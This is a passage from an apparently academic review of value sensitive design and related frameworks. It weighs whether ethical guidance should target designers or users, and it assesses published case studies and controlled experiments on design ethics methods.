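Croy objects instead that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and a developer who can't predict a technology's effects can't tell how much correctability is worth buying. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Some mistakes will also turn out to be trivial. Croy concludes that Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance, because most technologies lie somewhere between total uncertainty and knowledge that comes too late. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908. Where knowledge is scarce, he recommends that developers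 pursue several options and make sure some are easy to correct.

The school's tracking app is more like the electric car. Czeskis and colleagues had interviewed families about such devices by 2010, and a company could learn a lot from that research before writing any code. This strengthens the case for guiding designers of familiar kinds of product. It also strengthens the case for guiding users, because anyone who can predict the effects well enough to advise the company can also advise the parents.

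Households also face this dilemma on a small scale. Before installing the app, the parents don't know how it will affect their daughter. After a year they know, but by then they may panic without it, and the school may have stopped phoning home about absences. A family can set rules most easily before it adopts a technology, perhaps with a date for reconsidering them, and a designer can't do that for the family.

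### Values that change in use

Even knowing people's values perfectly at the start would not be enough, because those values can change. In *Design for value change* (2018), van de Poel observed that the VSD literature had paid little attention to how values change while people adopt and use a system. His later chapter distinguishes five kinds of change. The third example below is invented, and the health example follows van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) in *Value Change and Technological Design*.

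| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges or becomes more prominent in society | Sustainability, in the second half of the twentieth century |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, once people learn that a product has unexpected health effects |
| The relative importance of values changes | Safety gains on privacy after an accident near the school |
| People understand a value differently | Privacy, after Google Glass |
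| The same value requires different features | Safety, in a ship made of composites rather than steel |

In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, and found people articulating new meanings of privacy. Van de Poel explains that people felt the glasses intruded on them even when the camera wasn't recording. A designer who treated privacy only as control over information would have missed this. Members of the public did this conceptual investigation themselves, after they had encountered the device.

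Researchers have mostly responded with more advice for designers. Van de Poel suggests making systems adaptable, flexible and robust, and monitoring them after release. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* describes a white paper that helps designers plan for changes in values. Its example is social media, where, after the rise of fake news and political polarisation, "truth" and "harm prevention" emerged as values for deciding which messages to allow.

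This is sensible, but users need some of the same knowledge. Van de Poel mentions the rebound effect, in which a product that uses less energy is cheaper to run, so people run it more and cancel out the saving. Designers can respond by changing the product, but somebody could also tell the owner of an efficient heater that leaving it on for longer will use up the saving.

### What designers control

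In Donia and Shaw's review, Feng and Feenberg's *Thinking About Design* (2008) represents the low-agency view. Feng and Feenberg object to writers such as Donald Norman, who blamed much bad design on engineers, programmers and managers doing the work of professional designers. They argue that even writers who emphasise the constraints that clients and employers impose overlook what a whole culture takes for granted.

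Feng and Feenberg illustrate this with the refrigerator. Engineers know how to generate and store cold, but that knowledge doesn't determine how big a refrigerator should be. The right size depends on family size and on whether families shop daily on foot or weekly by car. Feng and Feenberg call such social standards the "technical code" of a device. Designers may follow the code without noticing, because the alternatives never occur to them.

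For years refrigerator makers routinely used CFCs. Environmentalists then argued that these chemicals endangered the ozone layer, and they did more than the profession's own methods to reopen the question of how to cool a refrigerator. A values workshop for refrigerator designers might have raised the question earlier, but only if someone there had thought to question the coolant.

Feng and Feenberg accept that designers have substantial influence and sometimes control the outcome. Their evidence is a set of historical examples, which can show that culture matters but not how much. Still, the examples are enough to cast doubt on the argument that, because designers make the decisions, they are the only people worth advising.

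The designer of an app may not control the system it runs on. In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (2021), Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues examine Apple's iPhone software. Until 2019, iPhone owners could set an app's access to their location to always, never or only while they were using the app. Apple then added "Ask Next Time", which lets people decide case by case. A company building the school's tracking app would have to design around that option, even if it had carefully weighed safety against privacy.

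In 2017 Apple also stopped apps from reading the hardware addresses of other devices connected to a phone. Some developers had been using those addresses to work out where people were despite the restrictions on location data. The change protected privacy but disabled apps that needed the addresses to provide network services. Developers can criticise such decisions in public or form coalitions against them, but Apple still decides. By contrast, no single company controls Bitcoin and similar systems. Changing the software requires agreement from developers, many of the "miners" who validate transactions, currency exchanges and people who own the currency.

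So the claim that designers make the decisions is true only if "designers" includes platform owners and, in a few systems, some users. Apple's changes also weaken the claim that the important decisions come early. The company altered a product that millions of people already owned, which nobody could have done to the cars on the road in 1908. Friedman, Kahn and Borning expect such changes, since they describe repeated redesign in response to use as the more common pattern.

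### What users know and can do

Users often do not know what their software does, through no fault of their own. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a meeting in Leiden in November 2016, where 41 researchers met to plan the next decade of VSD. It notes that software increasingly runs on companies' own servers, so users see only the front end and power shifts towards the provider. Parents using a tracking app can see a location on a map, but not who else receives it or how long the company keeps it.

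Inattention is a separate problem. Brouwer and Galletly note that people accept cookies and click "OK" out of habit. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the claim that 95 to 99% of behaviour is unconscious. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that so precisely, but the habit is common.

Neither problem is a good reason to withhold advice from users. People who lack information need it most, and where a company hides the facts, advice can at least help them decide what to ask and how to interpret a refusal. Habitual clicking is a reason to keep advice short and give it before the habit forms.

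A lack of options is a stronger objection, because guidance is useless to somebody with nothing to decide, but users' options vary a great deal. The girl's parents can refuse the app, limit it, postpone it or complain about it. They would have fewer choices if the school made the app compulsory, and in either case their daughter may have almost none, like the factory worker with no say over a machine. Designers also lack options when a manager or platform owner has already decided, yet nobody concludes that designers should receive no guidance.

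### Whether guiding designers excludes guiding users

Even if all the premises were true without qualification, they would show only that a researcher with time to advise just one group should advise designers. The conclusion that nobody should advise users also requires that such advice does harm or uses up effort that designers need. Writing a leaflet does take time away from developing a design method. But when a team has already interviewed families about tracking, turning the findings into a page of questions for parents takes little extra work.

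Van den Hoven's own example suggests that guidance for designers and guidance for users can work together. He imagines many people who each dump a little waste into a river. No single load is harmful, but together they pollute the water, and it is unclear whom to blame. His solution is to create a new option, an enforceable law that gives everyone a duty not to pollute, perhaps together with affordable water treatment. He presents this as a case where design works better than moral advice, and it probably would, but the law still depends on telling each person what not to do. Similarly, car makers fit seat belts, but somebody still has to tell passengers to wear them.

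Good design sometimes makes advice to users unnecessary, as when a browser blocks tracking cookies by default. More often, it changes the decision users face without removing it. An app that tells parents only when their child has arrived is better, but they still have to decide whether they want it and what they will do if an alert doesn't come.

### Blame and power

Another argument against guiding users is that advice to individuals shifts blame from firms and regulators to people with little power. If the tracking company publishes a guide to its privacy settings and a stranger later finds a child through the app, the company can say that the parents should have read the guide. A regulator may also feel less need to act if everyone seems to hold parents responsible. On this view, even accurate advice can do harm, because it changes what people think they can demand of a company.

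The danger is plausible, and Feng and Feenberg report something like it inside a company. They quote a career booklet in which a high-tech firm, studied by the researcher Gideon Kunda, warned employees not to blame "management" for unclear jobs or poor results. But this advice was given to workers in a technology company, so the example counts just as much against telling designers to be more ethical while their employers carry on as before. It also shows only that a firm tried to shift responsibility, not that anyone accepted it. The argument would be much stronger with evidence that advice to users has weakened regulation or excused a company.

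Brouwer and Galletly reply that responsibility should be shared. They criticise the usual focus on designers as too narrow, but they don't put the whole burden on users. They also call for understandable privacy settings, ethical guidelines that are part of an organisation's daily practice, and leaders who take responsibility for their technology. They want to move, in the words of their subtitle, "from individual responsibility to collective action", but they mainly set out principles and say little about how users would organise.

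Collective action answers part of the objection, because advice can tell people how to put pressure on those with more power. Telling parents to "check the app's privacy settings every month" leaves the whole job with them. Telling them to "ask the school who can see the map, and if it won't tell you, ask other parents to refuse the app with you until it does" puts pressure on the school. The Dutch campaign against smart meters shows that organised objectors can win. But organising takes time and contacts, and those who lack them are often the people with the most to lose. The blame argument is therefore a good reason to write advice of the second kind and to keep pressing for regulation, but a poor reason to write no advice.

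Power is also a weak point in the case for guiding designers. Friedman and colleagues admit in their 2021 article that VSD theory and projects "have not directly addressed the issue of power". They write that many projects assumed the research team's practices, an organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing. They add that researchers also have power, since they decide which stakeholders to hear and what counts as a finding. According to Van de Poel, when designers settle a conflict by negotiation, the compromise may suit the most powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised people and future generations.

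This candid admission makes it harder to assume that guidance for designers will protect everybody else. The article then lists five questions for future work on power. One is what training would help design researchers to recognise power dynamics and take responsibility for them. None is about how to help people with little power gain more, although the last, on using VSD to expose relationships of power, might be useful to campaigners.

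### Why the frameworks address designers

These arguments might justify focusing on designers, but they don't necessarily explain why the frameworks did so. Other possible causes lie in the frameworks' origins, funding and readership, and some are better documented than others.

| Possible cause | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| VSD's early task | Its founders had to show that designers could work with values at all | That later work stayed with designers for this reason |
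| Funding | Public research funders paid for much of the work | That funders' priorities decided who would receive guidance |
| Buyers of standards | IEEE 7000 addresses organisations and engineers | That organisations are its main buyers, and that this influenced the text |
| Place of publication | Many methods appear in academic papers, some behind paywalls | That academic careers discourage writing for the public |
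| Professional codes | Codes and accreditation rules define professionals' responsibilities | That the frameworks address professionals because of those rules |

The early history of VSD is the best documented. According to Friedman and colleagues, very little earlier work had dealt explicitly with values in technical design, and many people claimed that it could not be done. The first VSD projects, including the one on cookies, were meant to show that it could. The researchers therefore had a reason to write for the engineers they were trying to convince.

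Responsible innovation has a direct link with funders, since Stilgoe and colleagues wrote their framework for the UK Research Councils. Genus and Stirling find that work in this field concentrates on scientists, funders, policy makers and firms, while citizens can appear secondary. They connect the narrowness of EU policy with worries about economic competitiveness, which lead officials to ask how to carry out an innovation more often than whether to choose it. This interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that those worries caused the narrowness.

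There is less evidence on VSD. One European Research Council grant supported both van de Poel's 2018 article on designing for value change and Kudina's *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*. The acknowledgements in these works do not show that the funder asked for advice to designers, and in researching Google Glass, Kudina paid close attention to what the public said.

Sales figures by type of buyer would be the obvious test for standards. Brouwer and Galletly say that some AI guidelines and standards are aimed more at organisations, but think users would benefit from knowing them too. Galletly is responsible for the certification portfolio at EXIN, which offers digital skills exams, so she has a professional interest in wider training. Price is no longer much of an explanation for IEEE 7000, because IEEE now gives it away.

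Paywalls are a real obstacle, and Friedman and colleagues list them among the problems of power that VSD should deal with. Ihde's chapter on the designer fallacy is behind one. But the article by Friedman and colleagues is free to read and still has little practical advice for a parent, so paywalls can only partly explain the lack of direct guidance.

Professional codes probably matter because they give VSD a ready audience. In *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design*, Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues (2024) note that the American accreditation body ABET requires engineering students to learn to recognise their ethical responsibilities and consider the effects of their work on society. The Association for Computing Machinery's code includes privacy and confidentiality among its values. Lecturers who have to meet such requirements need material, and VSD fits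 well, but nobody is required to teach parents how to choose apps. Even so, Gammon and colleagues report that resources for teaching VSD have lagged behind the method, so the field has been slow to serve students too.

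## What published design projects show

The case for guiding designers assumes that designers who follow a framework make technology that serves people better. Finished projects are the obvious place to test that assumption. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) credited VSD with more than 200 case studies, but *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) found only 17 projects that used the whole method to develop a technology.

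### Seventeen projects in twenty years

Winkler and Spiekermann searched four online libraries for peer-reviewed work from 1996 to 2016 and added the papers on the website of Friedman's lab. They found 229 publications and obtained 219. Of these, 106 belonged to related fields, such as responsible innovation, and used none of VSD's three investigations. The remaining 113 included 63 that only analysed what particular values mean, 22 that contributed a technique and 11 that proposed extensions to VSD, which left 17 publications.

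Even 17 may be too high, because it includes the study of teenagers by Czeskis and colleagues, which ended with recommendations for people who build monitoring devices. But the count would also miss any company that used VSD and published nothing about it.

Winkler and Spiekermann checked each project for five outcomes: a list of stakeholders, a definition of the values at stake, an account of likely harms and benefits, a way of dealing with tensions between values, and technical measures that address the values. They also asked whether other researchers could repeat the methods. These criteria suit a review of methodology, but a project could meet all of them without anybody using the product.

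| What the project reported | Projects (of 17) | What this says about users |
|---|---|---|
| Technical measures that address the values | 17 | The team proposed features for them, which may or may not work |
| Empirical methods in repeatable detail | 11 | Other researchers could check what people told the team |
| Likely harms and benefits | 9 | The team tried to predict the effects on people |
| Participants' demographics | 7 | Readers can judge whether participants resemble the likely users |
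| Possible value tensions | 7 | The team noticed that people's interests might conflict |
| Iteration between investigations | 4 | The team had a chance to correct its mistakes |
| A repeatable way of identifying stakeholders | 3 | Readers can look for groups the team overlooked |

Winkler and Spiekermann call it "alarming" that only four projects reported iteration. Iteration was useful in the cookie project, one of the four, because the team learned from trials that its controls could distract people. But a team can revise a design several times and still end up with something few people want. The count may also be too low, since some teams could have revised their designs without reporting it.

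The order of work affects users too. Nine teams started with conceptual work, then studied people, then worked on the technology. Seven went straight from conceptual to technical work and studied people afterwards, when those people could probably influence less of the design.

Ten of the 17 projects did not report their participants' demographics, so readers cannot judge whom the findings apply to. A team that tests a bus app on ten students, for example, learns little about how it would suit an 80-year-old passenger with poor eyesight. Reporting demographics made the other seven projects' evidence easier to interpret but did not make it stronger.

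Seven teams recognised possible value tensions, but only the team behind the groupware project used a structured method to address them. Winkler and Spiekermann could not tell how the other six resolved theirs. One of the 17 projects concerned GPS tracking in dementia care. Relatives may want to know where the wearer is, while the wearer may want to go out unobserved. How designers resolve such a conflict matters more to users than whether they recognised it.

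Users also had less say in the features than the method's name suggests. Eleven teams worked from existing technology and matched known features to values, for example encryption to security. They relied mostly on their own knowledge, with some help from sources such as interviews and customer reviews.

### What later reviews add

According to Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review by Gerdes and Frandsen concluded that researchers often neglect VSD's technical investigations. This would be a serious gap for users, because a study that analyses values and interviews people but never develops a technology gives them nothing new to use.

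Cociancig and Heuer did not find the same neglect in work on artificial intelligence. They searched the publication database Scopus for studies from 2000 to 2024 with "value sensitive design" in the abstract and found 474. They kept 37 that applied at least one of the three investigations to an AI system without altering the method. Of those 37, 21 used all three.

Cociancig and Heuer found only one study that reported iteration, a much lower proportion than in the earlier review. The count seems to depend on a strict definition of iteration, since they also describe several teams that tested and refined prototypes. Other teams collected users' opinions of a prototype but published their results before redesigning it to fix the problems users had identified.

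Autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 studies and privacy in 15. None addressed universal usability, meaning technology that everybody can use. Only one mentioned generative AI, so this literature offers little evidence about the chatbots that many people now use every day.

*Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (Long, Novak and Walsh, 2024) looked for elements of VSD in health AI research, whether or not the researchers used the name. The review narrowed 819 publications from 2022 to January 2024 to nine studies. Six of the nine mainly identified values, and only two included prototyping.

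Two of the nine come closer to showing what happened when people used a system. Helenason and colleagues tested software that helps family doctors recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors assessing images diagnosed more accurately and missed fewer cancers with the software than without it. Because the study only compared having the tool with not having it, it cannot show whether attention to doctors' values made the tool any better.

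Wang and colleagues studied SnehAI, a chatbot that gives young people in India information about sexual health. Its 135,263 users exchanged 8.2 million messages with it. Few projects in this literature have reached so many people, and this much use suggests that people found the chatbot worth talking to. These counts don't measure whether it helped anyone make a better decision about contraception. Wang and colleagues analysed the chatbot using a theory of what a technology allows people to do, rather than value sensitive design.

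Even a carefully designed system needs approval before its release. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) examine how governments deploy systems for sharing data. They start from the uncertainty over whether VSD can guide a binding advance decision about deployment, and identify three limits on its ability to justify such a decision. Their argument is conceptual, but it suggests one reason a well-designed prototype might never reach its intended users.

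### Cookies in the Mozilla browser

The cookie project aimed at informed consent. In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten identified six remaining problems in existing browsers and suggested remedies. Friedman, Howe and Felten (2002) then set four goals for a redesign and built their improvements, including the cookie sidebar, into Mozilla. They wanted users to be aware of cookies at the edge of their attention.

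The software worked, and people tried it. But Friedman and colleagues describe their testing as formative evaluation, done to improve the design during development. If several people overlook a button, for example, the team can make it bigger and test again. This is a good way to find faults, and it doesn't require a large sample, a comparison group or a long trial.

To find out whether the sidebar helped people give informed consent, researchers could have given some people the modified browser and others an ordinary one. After six months, they could have asked both groups what their cookies were for and checked whether the people with the sidebar still looked at it. No such study of the Mozilla project is known. Most people now encounter cookies through website banners, so the project's influence on everyday consent is hard to see, whatever it achieved as research.

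### Buses, drivers and blind passengers

Two of the 17 projects in Winkler and Spiekermann's review dealt with real-time information about buses. In 2013, Watkins and colleagues studied what bus drivers thought of tools that give passengers this information. The drivers are indirect stakeholders, so asking them was a good application of VSD, but their opinions are not evidence that passengers benefited. To show that, researchers would have to compare the waiting times or satisfaction of passengers with and without the information.

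GoBraille, a bus information system for blind and deaf-blind people, aimed to increase passengers' independence. All ten blind participants in the user studies said that it made them more independent. The team also reported iterating on the design. The result is encouraging, and users are well placed to judge their own independence. But ten people who agreed to help with a project may judge it generously, and their opinions may change after months of everyday use. Another app with the same arrival times might also have pleased them just as much.

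### Virtual reality for back pain

Smits, van Goor and colleagues (2022) examine patients' experiences much more closely in *Evaluating value mediation in patients with chronic low-back pain using virtual reality*. They say VSD researchers rarely study how a new technology affects users' values, and that this leads people to assume a value in the design will also appear in use.

The technology was Reducept, a virtual reality game that aims to teach people to manage chronic pain without more medication or invasive treatment. Players travel through the body in a spaceship, learn how pain works, and shoot at small creatures that represent it. Twenty patients at a Dutch pain clinic took a headset home and were supposed to use it every day for four weeks. The researchers interviewed 17 of them beforehand and all 20 afterwards.

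Before the trial, the patients' accounts of life with pain involved six values: health, self-perception, safety, hope, autonomy and social comfort. Afterwards, their accounts also involved privacy, accessibility, and physical and practical comfort. They still defined the original values the same way but experienced several of them differently.

Half the patients reported periods of less pain, though three of them felt the relief only while wearing the headset. More than half felt more in control of their pain. One woman took less medication, and another cancelled an operation because she felt the game had worked for her. Yet when asked whether virtual reality had made them feel healthier, all but one of the patients said it had not. A questionnaire with only one of these questions would have produced misleading results.

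The interviews also revealed harms that a designer might have missed. Patients learned in the game that chronic pain often comes from the brain rather than from physical damage, and five took this to mean they were making up their pain. "My pain is not an illusion!" one said. Three were bitterly disappointed that the treatment had not done what they hoped. Some patients felt unsafe because they couldn't see or hear their surroundings, and two would play only when alone with the doors locked. Two who wanted to continue after the trial found the headset and monthly licence too expensive.

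One patient dealt with her fear by playing only in the daytime with the radio on, which other patients could try right away. Smits and colleagues instead recommend that headsets let users see the room without taking them off. That is a better solution for future buyers, but it doesn't help people who already own the old model. Most of the other recommendations are also for designers, researchers and people who provide treatment.

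Smits and colleagues argue that studying real users reveals more benefits than speculation. For example, one critic had worried that patients would feel let down when they returned from a virtual body to their own. Smits and colleagues found no sign of this, and three patients felt physically stronger. The finding is reassuring, but a four-week study of 20 patients would usually miss a harm that affects one patient in a hundred, and could not detect one that takes a year to develop. All the participants found the game boring by the end, which makes its longer-term effect particularly uncertain.

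The patients also had unusually good support. A researcher visited each of them to explain the headset, and the team phoned after one and two weeks, ran a helpdesk and fixed every technical fault. Only three of the 20 patients were men. One person analysed all the interviews, and another analyst might have sorted the patients' remarks into different values.

Everyone interviewed had used the headset, so the interviews had no comparison group. They were part of a larger randomized study, whose measurements Smits and colleagues left for separate publication. A randomized study can show whether the game relieves pain, but not whether VSD makes a better game. Smits and colleagues evaluated a company's existing product, and their suggestions for improving it would need another trial.

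### The missing collection of failures

VSD's leaders have been frank about the limits of their early evidence. In the 2021 article's section on evaluation, Friedman and the philosopher Pieter Vermaas write that the first projects offered "proof-of-concept". The finished artifact and the account of its design process served as the evidence of success.

One working example was enough to answer the early sceptics, but an established method needs stronger evidence. Friedman and colleagues accept this and say researchers should now ask how to do value sensitive design well and what its impacts are.

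They propose a "stock" of projects that succeeded or failed, in whole or in part, for researchers and designers to study. They note that collections of design case studies usually contain only successes. Such collections are poor evidence of how often a method works. Suppose 100 teams use a method and 30 produce something people like. If most of the 30 publish and most of the others don't, a reader will conclude that the method nearly always works.

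There is little sign that anyone has built the stock proposed at the workshop. Friedman's lab lists papers on its website, but a list of papers is not such a stock. About eight years after the workshop, in 2024 and 2025, Cociancig and Heuer still had to assemble their sample from a general publication database. Some disappointments have been published, but readers have to come across them one at a time. One example is a telemedicine start-up that tried value-based engineering and failed to win over the doctors' associations.

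A collection would also need rules for deciding what counts as a failure of the method. Friedman and colleagues point out that a project may fail because of an unskilful designer, a poorly framed task or careless use of the method, rather than because of VSD itself. They are right, but VSD becomes hard to criticise if its supporters credit it with every success and blame the designer for every failure. Teams could address this by writing down, before they start, which values they want to support, how they will tell whether they have done so, and what they would regard as failure.

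Friedman and colleagues list several ways to evaluate VSD as a whole. One is to show that stakeholders find its results more acceptable than those of standard design. Another is to apply it to projects where standard design has already failed. A third is to convince particular audiences that it works. That would help VSD spread, but people can be convinced of things that aren't true, and a good demonstration often does this faster than a good study.

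### What case studies cannot show

A case study of a VSD project shows how the project turned out, but not how it would have turned out without VSD. Suppose the company with the school tracking app follows VSD, replaces the live map with arrival alerts, and finds a year later that 80 of 100 families are satisfied. VSD made almost no difference if an ordinary design team would have satisfied 78 families, but a large difference if that team would have satisfied only 50.

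More cases of the same kind don't solve this problem, because teams that choose VSD may care more about users to begin with, have more time or work for more generous funders, and any of these could improve the product.

A better test would randomly assign many teams to VSD or their usual process, with the same brief, budget and deadline. Families would then use the apps for a year without knowing which method had produced theirs. Researchers could ask parents how worried they were and how often they checked, but they would also have to ask the children and the friends who walk home with them, because designers using VSD are meant to consider them too. If only the parents were happier, it would be hard to call the app a success by VSD's own standards.

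Such a trial would be expensive, because teams vary a great deal and each would produce only one app. Experiments on the early stages of design, like one Winkler published in 2023, are much cheaper, because they can compare the ideas people produce with different methods without anyone having to build them.

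## Controlled experiments with designers and engineers

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared value-based engineering (VBE) with product roadmapping, a common way to plan a digital product. In roadmapping, companies decide which features to add, and when, by looking at new technology, their competitors and what customers seem to need. Students who answered VBE's three ethical questions came up with more than three times as many ideas about values as they had when making a roadmap. Spiekermann created VBE and so had an interest in the result, but she and Bednar give enough detail for readers to judge how much of the gain came from the questions.

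### Roadmaps and ethical questions

The participants were 71 master's students in information systems who had studied both computing and business. Twelve worked on an app for bike couriers who deliver restaurant meals, and 24 on an imaginary smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine. A year later, the other 35 worked in 18 teams on a telemedicine system that a start-up's chief executive presented to them. This left 54 sets of answers to compare.

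Every student did both tasks. They had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and then made a roadmap. Several weeks later, after another six hours on ethical theory, they answered the three questions about the same product. They earned course credit for the work and later took an exam on both methods.

Two coders independently sorted the ideas for the app and the bear into categories. Their agreement was 0.65 for the app and 0.69 for the bear, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two coders also sorted the telemedicine ideas. They initially agreed on 82% of them and settled the remaining differences through discussion. Bednar and Spiekermann don't report hiding from the coders which task an idea came from. Doing so would have been difficult because the content of some ideas hints at the task. For example, a remark about a child's character is unlikely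 to come from a roadmap.

| Product | Sets of answers | Value ideas in the roadmap | New value ideas from the ethical questions | Harms in the roadmap | New harms from the ethical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier app | 12 | 3.9 | 19.4 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Teddy bear | 24 | 4.4 | 16.1 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Telemedicine | 18 | 7.7 | 18.9 | 0 | 9.8 |
| All | 54 | 5.4 | 17.8 | 0 | 10.0 |

The figures are averages per set of answers. The overall gain of about twelve value ideas is very large, roughly 2.1 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the students differed from one another. The ethical questions also led students to mention about five groups of stakeholders beyond the two in a typical roadmap.

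### Whether the order explains the gain

All the students made the roadmap first, so they had more practice, more teaching and several weeks' familiarity with the product by the time they answered the ethical questions. Bednar and Spiekermann tried to correct for this by counting each idea only the first time a student had it. A student who wrote "privacy" in both tasks got credit for it only in the roadmap. This strict correction removed about 300 of the 1,264 value ideas from the ethical questions, but it can't remove the benefit of practice. Having half the students answer the ethical questions first would have dealt with that much better, and Bednar and Spiekermann advise caution because they did not randomise the order.

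Practice alone is unlikely to have raised the number of harms from zero to ten. A simpler explanation is that participants were asked about harms in the ethical questions but not in the roadmap task. The finding is still useful for companies that plan only with roadmaps, because their staff may know about harms that nobody has asked them to write down. But a plain instruction to list everyone the product might hurt could have produced many of the same answers, so it is unclear how much the ethical theories added.

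The threefold gain is also a total across three questions. The utilitarian question alone produced 9.3 new value ideas, about 1.7 times as many as the roadmap. The question about character added 5.9 and the one about duties 2.5. A second and third round of roadmapping would probably have added more ideas too.

Bednar and Spiekermann also found that the ideas from the ethical questions were more original, meaning that fewer students had them. These ideas averaged 0.60, against 0.30 for those from the roadmap, on a scale where an idea that everyone has scores 0. The correction for repeats may have inflated this difference, because students had often already listed common ideas such as IT security in the roadmap, and the correction removed these from their second list and left the rarer ones.

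### What each ethical question adds

The same researchers had already compared the three theories in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022). Both publications use the same students and 1,264 ideas, so neither independently confirms the other, but the earlier one shows what each question contributes.

| Question | Value ideas | Different values named, out of 113 | Most common kind of idea |
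|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 583 | 78 | Values that serve as a means, such as efficiency (47%) |
| Virtue | 386 | 79 | Virtues, such as patience (66%) |
| Duty | 295 | 74 | Values that matter for their own sake, such as freedom (57%) |

The utilitarian question produced the most ideas but not a wider range of values, because many students named the same ones, such as health and privacy. Answers to the virtue question included 44 of the 47 virtues on the whole list. For example, students worried that a child who always had a digital companion might lose courage. In answer to the duty question, students named equality and freedom, but more than half the participants also named privacy, often for a second time. Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that some of them were repeating what everyone says about technology rather than thinking about duty.

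The students always answered the questions in the same order, so tiredness might explain why the last one, about duty, produced the fewest ideas. Two pilot studies make that less likely. In one, the duty question came second and still produced the fewest ideas. In the other, different people used different theories, and the ranking was the same.

Participants largely overlooked the natural environment in response to all three questions. Only about 1% of the value ideas concerned it, even though a smart teddy bear is harder to dispose of than an ordinary one. Bednar and Spiekermann can't tell whether the theories or their own instructions caused this. A company using VBE could add a question about the environment, but the result is awkward for a method meant to reveal what other planners overlook.

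### Does the word "value" make a difference?

Winkler avoided the problem of order in his 2023 experiment by giving each person only one task, chosen at random. He recruited 293 people through a university mailing list, 85% of them students, and asked them to imagine that only one navigation app was on the market. They then wrote down what its makers should never forget. Each of the five groups received a different definition and a different version of the question:

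- which goals the app should help to achieve;
- which needs it should satisfy;
- which human values it should embody, with a definition close to VSD's;
- which "material values" it should carry, with a definition based on the theory behind IEEE 7000;
- which user requirements it should meet (the control group).

People spent an average of 4.9 minutes on this and wrote about four statements each. Two coders who did not know which group each statement came from broke the statements down into 40 functional requirements (what the app should do, such as show the arrival time) and 49 non-functional requirements (how well it should do it, such as give precise times).

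Winkler then scored the requirements for innovative and ethical potential. A group's requirements had more innovative potential if there were more of them, if few other people had thought of them, and if they were technically mature, meaning that engineers could build them without much difficulty. They had more ethical potential if people expected them to be good for individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the long-term use of the app. Another 162 people, again mostly students, rated technical maturity and the five ethical criteria. Each person rated 11 randomly chosen requirements on a seven-point scale.

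| Outcome | Functional requirements | Non-functional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Number per person | Material values 2.23, goals 3.44, control 3.63 | No significant difference |
| Originality (0 to 1) | No significant difference | Human values 0.96, control 0.95 |
| Technical maturity (1 to 7) | No significant difference | Material values 5.91, goals 5.76 |
| Effect on the economy (1 to 7) | No significant difference | Human values 5.61, control 5.75 |
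| Effect on individuals, society, the environment and long-term use | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The clearest effect was that people who thought about material values produced fewer functional requirements than either the goals group or the control group, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Confusion isn't an obvious explanation, because the groups found their definitions about equally easy to understand. Winkler suggests that fewer functions and just as many demands for quality might lead to a more innovative design. That is possible, but a shorter list of functions also gives an engineer less to build from, and the experiment doesn't show which would happen.

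The other differences were tiny, and with so many comparisons one or two could easily be due to chance. Winkler prints the same test statistic for technical maturity and for the effect on the economy, so one may be a misprint.

Neither definition of value increased ethical potential. Although the definition of human values mentioned ethics and morals, the group given it scored slightly lower than the control group on the economy and no differently on anything else. Winkler calls the results inconclusive and says that engineers can't expect much from simply replacing "goals" with "values". His scoring may have missed real differences because the raters had to make hard judgments, such as how precise arrival times would affect a stable society based on solidarity. He suggests that experts on sustainability might have answered differently.

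This experiment did not test VSD or VBE as a whole, since participants had only five minutes and did not analyse stakeholders or answer the three ethical questions. But if the word "value" has so little effect by itself, the students in Bednar and Spiekermann's experiment probably wrote longer lists because of the detailed questions, the teaching or the extra time, and that experiment can't separate these effects.

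### The ACM code and eleven dilemmas

A method can help people see a problem without changing what they decide. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested decisions more directly. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions, but the researchers knew of no earlier test of whether it worked.

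The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. All participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other half only that the company had strong ethical standards. Participants then read 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that real developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

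The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal and asked whether the participant would write software to cheat a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

However, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. McNamara and colleagues report how many people chose each answer rather than effect sizes, and some of these numbers differ between the groups. In a dilemma about collecting users' data, 52% of students with the code and 35% without it chose the same option. Among professionals, the figures were 59% and 46%. With groups this small, these differences may or may not be due to chance. The control group had also been told that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared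 a detailed code with a general reminder rather than no reminder. In other fields, several similar studies have found that codes reduce unethical decisions, while others have found no effect.

A follow-up analysis was more encouraging. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they had recognised any news stories. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from well-known cases than from a code. But students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, and the study did not randomise who knew about the scandal. A trial could easily test the idea by giving half the participants a short account of the scandal a week before the dilemmas.

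### Training with a card game

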